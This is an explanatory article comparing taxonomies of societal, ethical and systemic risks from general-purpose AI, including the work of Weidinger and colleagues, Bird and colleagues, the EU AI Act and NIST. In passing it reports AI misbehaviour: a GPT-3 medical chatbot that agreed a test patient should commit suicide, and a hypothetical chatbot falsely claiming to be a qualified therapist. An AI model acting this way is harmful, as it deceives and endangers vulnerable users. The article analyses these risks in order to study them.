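# Taxonomies of societal and ethical risks from general-purpose AI, compared with taxonomies of large-scale systemic risk

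## What does an AI risk taxonomy classify, and what is its scope?

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. It runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to several tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one task, such as playing chess.

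An AI risk taxonomy is a list of risks sorted into categories by some rule. Researchers have written many of them for general-purpose AI because the same model can be used in a hospital and in a toy, which creates many different risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 taxonomies and similar frameworks, all but five of them from after 2020, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. Of the 74, 27 don't define what type of AI they cover. The same word can also have different meanings in different taxonomies. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance, and a remedy for one does little for the other.

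The taxonomies also differ in how large a harm must be to be included. Taxonomies of societal and ethical risks include harms of any size, down to an insult to one user, while taxonomies of large-scale systemic risk include only risks that could affect whole societies, economies or humanity.

### Harm, risk and source of risk

A harm is an outcome that sets back the interests of people, groups, institutions or other beings. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, covers a very broad range of possible victims, from individuals to the planet. To count as a harm, an outcome must also leave the victim worse off than in some other situation. A companion document on AI that generates text and images, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), notes that people can disagree about which situation to compare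 with, especially when the complaint is that an AI system treats two groups differently.

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has nearly the same wording in Article 3(2), and NIST and Bengio and colleagues define the word in the same way. (Article 3 contains dozens of definitions, but none of harm.)

This is less precise than it looks, because somebody still has to decide what counts as the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one particular interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction does so during the year. Suppose the first chance is one in a million and that interactions are independent of each other. Over *n* interactions, the chance of at least one harm is then

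1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

which comes to about 63% for a million interactions and 99.995% for ten million. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. One interaction each, at those odds, would mean roughly 700 harms a week. So the same product is very safe for any given user and almost certain to hurt somebody. Both figures are correct, and an author who writes "low risk" owes the reader an explanation of which one is meant.

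A source of risk is a cause or condition, such as biased training data or poor security, that contributes to a harm. Lists of risks easily mix sources with harms. NIST does this openly in its twelve risks of generative AI, labelling each by its outcome, its object or its source. "Environmental Impacts" is an outcome, "Data Privacy" is the object at risk, and "Value Chain and Component Integration" is a source. This mix may well suit a company working through a checklist, but it makes the entries hard to count or compare, because one incident can belong under several of them.

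### One rejected applicant, several categories

An Amazon hiring tool shows how much the classification of a risk depends on the sorting rule. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, drawing on a 2018 press report. The tool ranked applicants by their CVs and marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The developers corrected for this, but the tool still disfavoured women because it had learned from Amazon's own hiring history, which had the same bias. Amazon had too little data on successful female applicants to retrain the tool, and it stopped the project.

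That tool was built for one purpose, so its main danger was fairly easy to guess. In comments to NIST, CDT (2024), a US digital-rights organisation, argued that a system built only to scan CVs may carry a high risk of job discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, while both risks are unknown for a general-purpose model considered in the abstract. If an employer builds a CV screener on a general-purpose model, and it rejects a qualified woman because she is a woman, where does this harm belong in a taxonomy?

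A taxonomy could classify risks by cause. Slattery and colleagues sort each risk by who or what caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The rejection would probably count as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. One could also argue that people caused it, since they chose the training data and switched the tool on. Slattery and colleagues keep an "Other" category for risks where humans and AI share the blame or the cause is unclear, and about a fifth of the risks they coded fall into it.

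A taxonomy could also classify risks by kind of harm. Bias researchers distinguish two kinds, and one is allocative harm, the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities between social groups. For example, a woman suffers allocative harm when she is denied an interview that a man with the same record would have got.

Representational harm means stereotyping, demeaning or misrepresenting a social group. An image generator that draws every software developer as a man does this, even if no one loses a job as a result.

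The screener may well do both at once, since treating "women's" as a mark against a CV is demeaning as well as costly.

Risks can also be sorted by whom they harm. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) links each risk to its stakeholders, meaning the people or groups that build, supply data to, use, regulate or are affected by an AI system. In this scheme, the recruiter is the user and the applicant is an "affected party", who may never learn that the tool exists. A list of risks to users would leave out the risks to her.

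The rejected applicant's case can also belong in a taxonomy of large-scale risk, depending on how many employers use the model. The harm may be one lost interview or one employer's skewed workforce, but it is much larger if thousands of employers screen with the same model and all wrongly reject her. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations relying on the same algorithm and therefore making similar mistakes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how bias in one leading language model could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

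The case also shows that what counts as a harm depends on the baseline. If Amazon's human recruiters had been passing over women for years, a tool that copied them might have left a given applicant no worse off than before. Most people would still call her rejection a harm because they would compare it with fair treatment, but someone comparing it with the old hiring process could honestly disagree.

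No single sorting rule is the right one. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks, that sorting all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but help nobody. They judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests something useful to do. By that test, each of the sorting rules above can be useful. Sorting by cause helps identify the people who chose the training data, sorting by victim helps identify whom to consult or compensate, and sorting by scale helps show whether the employer can fix the problem alone.

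### The dimensions of scope

A taxonomy's scope determines what it includes, whereas its sorting determines how those items are grouped. Scope has at least six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Which kinds of AI count | Bird and colleagues cover only models that turn text into images |
| Cause | What has to bring the harm about | Bengio and colleagues focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities |
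| Who is harmed | Whose losses count | NIST counts anyone from one individual to the planet |
| Scale | How far the harm has to reach | Critch and Russell cover harm to a whole society, including harm to individuals that is widespread enough |
| Time horizon | How far ahead the list looks | Weidinger and colleagues leave out risks that need capabilities several years away |
| Stage of the model's life | Design, training, use or retirement | Weidinger and colleagues concentrate on models in operation and mostly set training aside |

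Time horizon can mean either when the technology will exist or how long the harm takes to unfold. Weidinger and colleagues limit their scope by the first. NIST illustrates the second with the example of a deepfake, a realistic fake image, which can distress its victim at once, while disinformation may wear down trust in public institutions over years. Bird and colleagues restrict themselves to "immediate risks", yet their table includes political polarisation. This is consistent if "immediate" describes the technology, since image generators that already exist can cause harm that develops slowly.

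Scale is also easy to confuse with severity. One patient's death after bad medical advice is an extremely severe harm but small in scale, while a slight nuisance to every user of a popular chatbot is minor but large in scale.

### "Not limited to large-scale risks"

The comparison between the two kinds of taxonomy goes back to a passing remark in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 86 papers to list the risks that could affect entire societies or economies. In their survey of earlier work, they mention taxonomies of societal and ethical risks "that are not limited to large-scale risks", citing Weidinger and colleagues (2021) and Bird and colleagues (2023).

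This remark means that the two earlier lists set no minimum size for a harm, so each can include both an insult and a society-wide harm. Weidinger and colleagues include rising inequality, environmental damage and a general loss of trust in shared information, and Bird and colleagues include job replacement and socio-political instability. A large-scale taxonomy would still include society-wide harms but would leave out insults, unless they add up to something bigger.

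The remark is also slightly too broad in describing both earlier works as taxonomies of general-purpose AI. One covers language models and the other covers text-to-image models, so they differ from the 2024 list in technology as well as in scale. If a risk is missing from one of them, the reason may be the kind of model that taxonomy covers.

These taxonomies do not come from two rival camps. Uuk and colleagues cite the older lists to show that nobody had yet made a systematic taxonomy of large-scale risks, and they do not argue that the older lists' wider scope was an error. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-authored all three works.

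### Three meanings of "systemic"

Large-scale taxonomies often use the phrase "systemic risk", which has at least three meanings in the sources that writers on AI draw on.

The oldest meaning of "systemic risk" comes from finance, where the term refers to the collapse of a whole system. Hacker and colleagues trace it through research on the bank runs of the 1930s, in which the failure of local banks set off further failures. They quote a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. A single bank's failure becomes systemic when it causes other banks to fail. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies a version of this idea to AI, using a test of whether a risk could impair all or part of a sector and seriously damage the real economy.

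The EU AI Act has its own definition, in Article 3(65), and it mentions no collapse. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk has to meet several conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This can be due to the models' reach, or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety or society as a whole.
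- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means that it can spread from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

Article 3(64) adds that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the threshold rises with every new generation of models. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition.

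Hacker and colleagues object to the first condition because they see no reason why discrimination on a huge scale should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. The hiring example supports their objection, since a mediocre model inside most of a country's recruitment software would be enough to cause such discrimination. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition, but they describe it as "large-scale societal risks" and searched for papers on AI in general as well as on general-purpose AI, so their list is in practice looser than the law on this condition.

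Bengio and colleagues use a third meaning, in which systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In their glossary, they describe these risks as arising from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This nearly reverses the Act's definition, which requires a link to capabilities, and they warn readers that the EU uses the term differently.

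Three cases show how much the meanings differ. The first is the "flash crash" of 2010. Critch and Russell recount that trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

| Case | Finance | EU AI Act | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms set off a market crash | Yes | No, these were not general-purpose models | No, for the same reason |
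| A leading model helps someone make a biological weapon | Only if a whole system breaks down as a result | Yes | No, they class it as malicious use |
| Employers hire fewer junior writers because of AI | No | Arguable: it depends on the size of the effect and on whether only the most advanced models cause it | Yes |

No case gets the same answer in all three columns, so two authors can agree on every fact about a biological weapon or a shrinking job market and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic. When a text uses "systemic risk" without saying whose definition it follows, the safest assumption is the Act's meaning, since Uuk and colleagues started from it.

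## What risks did Weidinger and colleagues list in 2021, and what did they leave out?

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, began listing the risks of language models in autumn 2020, when the company was building such models. They finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Weidinger and colleagues, 23 people in all, drew on research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as on news reports and analyses by civil society organisations. They added other risks from their own experience. They describe no search procedure and no rule for deciding what to include, so another team could not repeat the work to check for gaps. However, they call the list a starting point, and they planned to involve outside communities later.

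Weidinger and colleagues list 21 risks in six areas. In the table below, O marks risks they label "observed" and A marks risks they label "anticipated".

| Area | Mechanism | Kinds of harm | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust and toxic speech from its training data | Offence, allocative harm, unjust representation or treatment of marginalised groups | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination (O); exclusionary norms (O); toxic language (O); worse performance for some languages and groups (O) | Asked what a family is, a model describes a married man and woman with children |
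| II. Information hazards | The model outputs private or safety-critical information that its training data contain or imply | Privacy violations, safety risks | Leaking private information (O); correctly inferring private information (A); leaking or inferring other sensitive information (A) | The chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data |
| III. Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Deception, material harm, unethical acts by people who believe the model, wider distrust of shared information | False or misleading information (O); material harm from bad information, for instance in medicine or law (O); leading users to unethical or illegal acts (O) | A model tells a user with symptoms of an aneurysm that it is probably a hangover |
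| IV. Malicious uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | Damage to public debate, fraud, personalised disinformation, malicious code | Cheaper disinformation (A); fraud, scams and manipulation (A); code for cyberattacks or weapons (A); illegitimate surveillance and censorship (A) | A scammer has a model pose as a relative by email to get someone's bank details |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | A product engages the user directly in conversation | Unsafe use through misplaced trust, privacy violations, stereotypes spread by product design | Over-reliance on systems that seem human (A); exploiting users' trust (A); stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnicity (O) | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
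| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used products that run on the models benefit some groups far more than others | Inequality, loss of good and safe jobs, environmental damage | Environmental cost of running models (O); inequality and worse jobs (A); undermining creative work (A); unequal access to the benefits (O) | Customer-service staff end up checking a model's answers, at a faster pace and with less autonomy |

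Most of these examples are hypothetical, but Lee Luda was a real chatbot, and its maker was fined for collecting user data without consent.

### What the model learns and what people do with it

A language model learns to estimate how probable a piece of text is. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the conference version of the report, give the standard formula. For a text consisting of the words (or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ,

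P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Training adjusts the model until text like its training data gets a high probability.

The formula does not refer to fairness, privacy or truth, and the first three areas of risk follow fairly directly from this. If the training data contain prejudice, a model that performs well will reproduce it. If they contain somebody's phone number, the model may repeat it. Falsehoods are harder to eliminate, because a model can produce them even if all its training data are true. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may well give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which is not in the training data and may be false.

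The other three areas depend much more on people's decisions, such as running a scam, confiding in a chatbot or replacing a call centre. The mechanism for the sixth area, that some groups gain more than others, doesn't fit its environmental entry well, because a data centre uses the same amount of water and electricity however fairly the benefits are shared.

### "Observed" and "anticipated"

Eleven of the 21 risks are labelled "observed". The other ten are labelled "anticipated", which means that further analysis is needed to establish how likely they are and when they matter. Eight of the ten risks in the first three areas are observed, compared with three of the eleven in the last three areas. This is roughly what one would expect in 2021, when a researcher with access to a model could show in an afternoon that it produced slurs, but nobody could yet study an economy in which language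 models were widely used.

Weidinger and colleagues also use "observed" loosely. One observed risk is that a model leads users to do something unethical or illegal, but the evidence is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions. That's a failure by the model, but no user did anything wrong because of it. Likewise, when doctors tested a medical chatbot that ran on GPT-3, it agreed that a fictitious patient should commit suicide, which is alarming but harmed no one. The evidence on stereotyped assistants came from products such as voice assistants with female voices, most of which did not use language models at the time.

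An "anticipated" risk could already have a long history in other technologies. Bots flooded a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017 and made some opinions look far more popular than they were. Weidinger and colleagues still class disinformation as anticipated, because the open question was what language models would add. The split of eleven to ten is therefore better evidence of which risks researchers could already demonstrate in a model or a similar product than of which harms had happened by 2021.

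### From one conversation to a whole economy

Weidinger and colleagues do not sort their risks by scale, but their format suggests a distinction between risks that can occur within a single conversation and those that can't, such as a shrinking labour market. They illustrate the risks in the first five areas with short invented dialogues between a user and a model, but omit the dialogues in the sixth because its risks don't suit a question-and-answer format.

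The harms in the first area fall on individuals and social groups. They can grow if models come to supply much of what people read, because majority views may then crowd out others, and people who pick up a model's phrasing pass it on to the next model's training data. In the second area, the typical victim is one person whose data is leaked, although a leaked trade secret can damage a company, and Weidinger and colleagues also mention military strategy. Harms in the third and fourth areas range most widely, from one patient or scam victim to a whole electorate. Those in the fifth mostly affect the user in the conversation, though a submissive female assistant demeans women generally. In the sixth, most of the harm is to economies and ecosystems.

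Two entries in the sixth area are clearly large-scale risks, and a third large-scale harm is part of an entry on misinformation.

The first is inequality. Weidinger and colleagues were more worried about the jobs that would replace lost ones than about widespread unemployment, which they thought was relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. The new jobs might include a few well-paid posts developing technology and many badly paid ones checking its output. Inequality could then rise, and political polarisation with it, even if the unemployment rate hardly changed.

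The environmental entry covers the energy, carbon emissions and cooling water involved in running models. Each query needs very little, so the harm arises only from many queries combined. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that robust data were lacking, but they cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that 80–90% of machine-learning work was running existing models rather than training new ones. They also warn that greater efficiency may not reduce the total, since developers may use the gains to build larger models.

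The 2021 taxonomy has no separate entry for loss of trust. Weidinger and colleagues discuss it under false and misleading information, where they describe how misinforming many individuals could leave a society without enough shared knowledge to make democratic decisions. They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

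This depends on how much reliance grows. Suppose people act without checking on 90% of the better model's answers and 1% of the worse model's. Then 0.9% of the better model's answers mislead someone (a 1% error rate × 90%), compared with 0.5% of the worse model's (a 50% error rate × 1%), so the argument holds. But if people acted without checking on just 10% of the worse model's answers, 5% of its answers would mislead someone, and it would be the more harmful model. The argument could still hold if people used the better model for much more serious decisions, which is part of what Weidinger and colleagues have in mind.

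### Stereotypes that no single output shows

Weidinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stereotyping. "Pointwise" stereotyping is visible in a single output. When researchers had GPT-3 complete analogies, for example, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases, and each of those answers is offensive by itself. "Distributional" stereotyping is a pattern across many outputs that are each harmless. The paper's examples include a model that always makes the villain male in its fantasy stories and one that uses passive verbs more often with women's names than with men's.

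A single story with a male villain gives a reader no evidence of bias. But if a fair model would make half its villains female, and the stories are independent, the probability of ten male villains in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten such stories are quite good evidence. Complaints and filters that deal with one output at a time will therefore miss the problem. To find it, somebody has to collect outputs and compare them.

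The distinction between pointwise and distributional harms is separate from scale, which is the number of people affected. A stereotype is distributional if somebody has to examine many outputs to find it. One child who reads a hundred stories from the same model could absorb a distributional stereotype that reaches nobody else. A single slur in an answer that a popular product gives to millions of users is pointwise, even though its scale is large.

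### Where a risk starts and where to fix it

Weidinger and colleagues look for the stage or decision at which each group of risks arises. They discuss how training data are chosen, how well the model avoids revealing those data, how it learns, how much computing it needs, how people deliberately use it, and who can access the resulting products.

Privacy shows why this is useful. If a chatbot reveals that a man is gay, he suffers much the same harm whether the model repeated a private post from its training data or guessed from the way he writes. But the two cases have different origins. Deleting the post from the training data would prevent only the leak. Preventing the guess might require a rule against that kind of inference.

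However, a risk can sometimes be fixed somewhere other than its source. To prevent leaks of private data used in training, developers can remove the data beforehand, use differential privacy (a family of methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person), or restrict who may use the model. A later fix is sometimes easier than removing private data from the source, particularly when the source is a large part of the web.

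Reducing one risk can also increase another. Tools that detect toxic language disproportionately flag harmless posts in African American English, so a developer who filters with them reduces insults but increases discrimination. A model that doesn't respond when a user mentions the Holocaust, yet discusses China's Cultural Revolution, may produce less hate speech and also less historical information. Listing these different risks together is useful because a team that works only on toxicity may never notice that its filter harms some users.

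The taxonomy doesn't sort risks by scale, but scale affects who can address them. A product team can stop giving its assistant a submissive female persona on its own. Weidinger and colleagues think misinformation needs joint action by policy-makers, civil society and others, because how much damage it does depends on the society where the model is used.

### What the 2021 list leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues state five main exclusions, with reasons of varying strength:

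- They leave out harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, problems in the hardware supply chain and most of the environmental cost of training. Their reason is simply that they focus on models in operation, and they refer readers to other work.
- They leave out risks that depend on specific applications, and give no reason.
- They leave out risks from multimodal models, which combine language with something else, such as images or robotics. They say that these models need their own assessments.
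- They leave out risks that depend on capabilities several years away. They note that research on existential risk and AI safety covers some of these.
- They leave out risks that depend on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and point to Nick Bostrom's book on the subject.

They also set aside the benefits of language models, so the list can't show whether any given model does more harm than good.

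Some of these boundaries are hard to maintain. The fifth area is entirely about conversational agents, which are an application, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge them in the 2022 version as the one exception to the rule. The environmental entry covers only the running of models, but most of the available evidence was about training. The 2022 version therefore cites the emissions from training Gopher, a DeepMind language model, which were 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as 300 passenger round trips between London and New York.

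Excluding applications also limits how a company can use the list. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes such taxonomies as useful maps of possible harms but too broad for assessing an individual product. False statements may be a high risk when a user asks for political information and a low one when the user wants help with a novel. A taxonomy of models in general can't distinguish these uses, so a company still has to assess the risks of its own product.

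The exclusion of capabilities "several years away" has become outdated fastest, because Weidinger and colleagues were counting from 2021. Their entry on weapons concerns computer code, for instance for malware or autonomous weapon systems, written by models whose code still needed human correction. Anyone who applied the same rule today would have to include everything that models have learned to do since. Weidinger and colleagues left out superintelligence because it was outside their scope, and they do not argue that it is unlikely or harmless.

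### The 2022 conference version

Weidinger and colleagues wrote a shorter version for a conference in Seoul in June 2022, in which they describe a somewhat more formal method. They report that they held workshops at DeepMind to identify existing and future risks, then searched the literature for gaps. They kept the six areas but renamed the first "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They set out the evidence and possible mitigations for each observed risk, and dropped the separate discussion of points of origin. Slattery and colleagues later adapted this version for the categories of their repository.

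The individual entries changed more than the headings suggest. Weidinger and colleagues merged the entries on leaks of private information and leaks of other sensitive information, moved unethical advice into the entry on material harm, and separated manipulation from the exploitation of private information. They still refer to 21 risks but list only 20 headings.

Two risks also switched labels. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, though much of the evidence had not changed. Both versions cite a student who wrote a convincing fake blog post with GPT-3 and research in which people failed to recognise machine-written fake news. Unequal access moved from observed to anticipated. The authors do not explain this change, although they now define "observed" more strictly, as a risk for which there is already evidence in language models. The labels are best read as informed judgements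 that the same people could revise within months.

### The 2023 version and its three layers

By 2023 the team had extended its scope from language models to systems that take in and produce any combination of text, images, audio and video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier taxonomies, including the team's own and the one by Bird and colleagues on image generators, into a new list. It again has six areas and 21 risks, though the set of risks has changed.

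The new list covers two subjects that were previously excluded, multimodal systems and exploitative data work. Multimodal systems are now the main subject, partly because combinations of media can cause harm that no single part does. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. Exploitative data work includes exposing the people who label data to toxic images and sound. Erosion of trust in public information now has its own entry, with the example of courts dismissing real video evidence as synthetic. Defamation and the use of someone's likeness without consent are also new entries, and the example of dangerous information is now how to create a new biological hazard. Surveillance and censorship had an entry in both earlier versions but no longer have one.

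The authors replaced the old labels with marks that show whether each example is real or hypothetical, which can confuse anyone comparing the versions. Environmental damage was labelled "observed" in 2021 and 2022, but its 2023 example, a net increase in carbon emissions from widespread use, is marked as hypothetical. The mark applies only to that example, not to the whole risk.

The larger change is a framework for testing systems, with three layers that each add more context. Misinformation is the authors' main illustration:

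- At the capability layer, evaluators test the system alone, for example by measuring how often it states falsehoods.
- At the human interaction layer, they study people using it. Whether users believe a falsehood may depend on who they are and on whether the product clearly labels synthetic content.
- At the systemic impact layer, they look at the society, economy or natural environment around the system. Whether falsehoods damage public trust depends partly on fact-checkers and other institutions that people can turn to.

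The new framework handles scale differently from the 2021 list, which mixed small-scale risks, large-scale risks and several that were both. Evaluators can examine the same risk at each layer, so a large-scale harm no longer needs to be a separate item. For dangerous biological information, they could test whether a model provides it, how hard it would be for a malicious user to apply it, and how the resulting hazard might spread.

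The third layer, "systemic impact", covers an AI system's effects on whatever surrounds it, from care in one clinic to whole economies. The term therefore does not mean the same thing as "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Three quarters tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. Most tested capabilities, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Even the 83 evaluations of representational harm left large gaps in coverage, such as stereotypes about disability, age and social class. The 2021 labels had much the same imbalance, because most of the observed risks were ones a researcher could find by testing a model alone. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, again found that most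 evaluations looked at the model and neglected its context. A year later, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) still called for measurements that apply to real-world performance.

The third layer is thin for good reasons. Small trials can mislead because some effects appear, and others cancel out, only after a whole market has adopted the technology. Studies after the fact can capture those effects, but it is hard to separate the effects of AI from everything else that changed, and the results arrive too late to prevent the harm. Forecasts come earlier, but they require guesses about how people will use AI. For example, knowing that a model can do half of a translator's tasks isn't enough to predict whether the translator will become more productive or lose the job.

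Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model's developers test its capabilities and that companies building products with it study their users. They say governments and other outsiders are often best placed to assess systemic impact. Under this division, a developer can test fairly well whether its model insults people, but would need a good deal of outside help to find out whether the model is making a country more unequal.

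## How do taxonomies sort risks by who is harmed and how?

Bird and colleagues group risks by topic, but for each risk they also list who has a stake in it and what kind of harm it does. For example, if someone uses a model to make a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe, the politician may lose an election, a voter may believe something false, and a photographer may discover that the model was trained on her pictures without permission. A taxonomy sorted only by topic would probably put all of these harms under "misinformation".

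This taxonomy covers only image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, so it has no entry for wrong medical advice or malicious code, two of the main worries about models that write text.

### From eight papers to 22 risks

Bird and colleagues started with eight "seed" papers and used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to find related work. Five of the seeds dealt with bias in training data or generated images, and the other three with deepfakes, synthetic media or diffusion, the technique behind the leading image generators of the time. The search returned more than 300 papers, of which 43 discussed text-to-image models in useful depth. Manual searches added another 40, most of them technical.

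None of the seeds was mainly about copyright, jobs or security, so the automated search was more likely to find work on bias. The manual searches may have made up for some of this.

The researchers also had their three headings in mind before they read the papers: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. They drew the individual risks from the papers, then looked for gaps by comparing research on other technologies and asking which stakeholders nobody had discussed. The list is therefore both a summary and a criticism of the literature. Another team could repeat the search, which isn't possible for the 2021 list of language-model risks, but it might well find different gaps.

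### Six groups of stakeholders

Bird and colleagues took four of their stakeholder groups (developers, users, affected parties and regulators) from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), a study of who needs explanations of AI systems and why. They leave out its fifth group, deployers, meaning those who put a system to work, and give no reason. The omission matters because a shopping site that adds an image generator to its app, for example, decides who can use the generator and for what, though it neither developed the model nor types the prompts.

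They add data sources, who create the images in a training set, and data subjects, who appear in them. For a wedding photo, the photographer is the source and the couple are the subjects. The photographer may mainly want to be paid while the couple want privacy, and the couple may disagree with each other about whether a company can use the picture.

One person can belong to several groups, as Langer and colleagues point out. An illustrator might be a data source because a model learned from her drawings, a user because she makes drafts with it, and an affected party because her clients now use it to make drafts without her. A cheaper and better model would help her as a user but hurt her as a data source and an affected party.

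Of the 22 risks, 18 list users, 17 list affected parties, and 15 list both. Data subjects and regulators appear six times each, and developers and data sources four times each. Listing users and affected parties therefore does little to distinguish one risk from another, and the rarer groups are more informative. Privacy infringement, for example, lists data sources, data subjects and regulators but no users, which makes sense if the main danger is that a model reproduces a private picture from its training data.

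The column also lists victims together with the people who cause the harm and the officials who have to respond to it. Bird and colleagues name users as stakeholders in fake pornography partly because users make it. They list regulators as stakeholders in sexualised images of children, where the only harm given is emotional, and presumably they don't mean that regulators suffer it. Readers usually have to check the accompanying text to find out who is harmed.

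### What the table shows

Six of the 22 rows appear below. The last two columns here count the works that Bird and colleagues cite as having predicted or studied each risk.

| Risk | Stakeholders | Harm | Works predicting it | Works studying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality bias | Users, affected parties | Representational | 3 | 3 |
| Pre-release moderation | Developers, affected parties | Psychological | 0 | 0 |
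| Sexual images | Data subjects, users, affected parties | Representational, emotional, financial | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy infringement | Data sources, data subjects, regulators | Loss of privacy | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud and scams | Users, affected parties | Emotional, financial | 5 | 0 |
| Socio-political instability | Users, affected parties, regulators | Loss of trust, incitement to violence | 6 | 1 |

The row on fraud cites five works that warned that criminals could use synthetic images to deceive people, who could lose money and suffer distress. Nobody in the reviewed literature had studied how often this happened with image generators. The row on pre-release moderation covers the workers who check a model's images before the public sees them. This work can damage their mental health, but none of the reviewed papers on image generators had raised the issue.

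Across the whole table, nine risks have both a prediction and a study behind them, six have only a study and three have only a prediction. Four have neither:

- religious bias and ageism, which share a row
- dialect bias, where a model works best for people who write prompts in standard American English
- harm to moderators before release
- cybersecurity threats, such as convincing pictures in phishing emails

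A blank means only that Bird and colleagues had found no prediction or study for text-to-image models by 2023. They do cite reports of psychological harm among people who moderate generative models, and a study of age bias in an older kind of face generator. The blanks are good evidence of a gap in the literature on text-to-image models, but they don't show that the risk is small.

Studies had measured six risks that the reviewed papers had not predicted. One is the sexualisation of children. A study found that a version of Stable Diffusion produced sexualised images more than 30% of the time for some prompts about girls as young as 12. Neither of the models tested exceeded 11% for boys of any age.

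### "Observed" means that somebody studied it

Bird and colleagues label the last two columns "anticipated", for risks that researchers predicted from their knowledge of the field, and "observed", for risks that somebody investigated empirically. A risk in their table can have both labels, whereas each risk on the 2021 list of language-model risks has only one.

As on the 2021 list, the evidence for an "observed" risk is often about the model rather than harm to people. The only study cited for sexual images is the paper that introduced Parti, an image generator. Such a paper can show that these models produce explicit pictures, but not how many people have found fake pictures of themselves or what happened to them afterwards. Bird and colleagues seem aware of this, since they call for interviews with victims.

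The evidence is weaker still for the largest harms. Polarisation and socio-political instability both count as observed because of a single study, and one of the findings Bird and colleagues take from it is about how people detect fakes. That finding is relevant to whether fakes could destabilise a country, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

### One person, a network or a whole community

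Bird and colleagues divide the harms of misinformation into three levels:

- **Individual harms** fall on a particular person or group. Examples include fake pornography in a smear campaign, blackmail, and identity theft for a scam.
- **Social harms** damage relations between people. Fakes can circulate in closed Facebook or WhatsApp groups, where fact-checking doesn't reach them, and the members may become less tolerant and harder to persuade.
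- **Community harms** affect political, social and financial systems, for instance through interference in an election or disruption of a market.

"Community" is the largest of the three levels, although most people don't use the word that way. The levels also classify an image's consequences more than the image itself. For example, a fake image of a local candidate could humiliate her, harden opinion against her in a few closed groups and decide an election, so the image would belong at all three levels.

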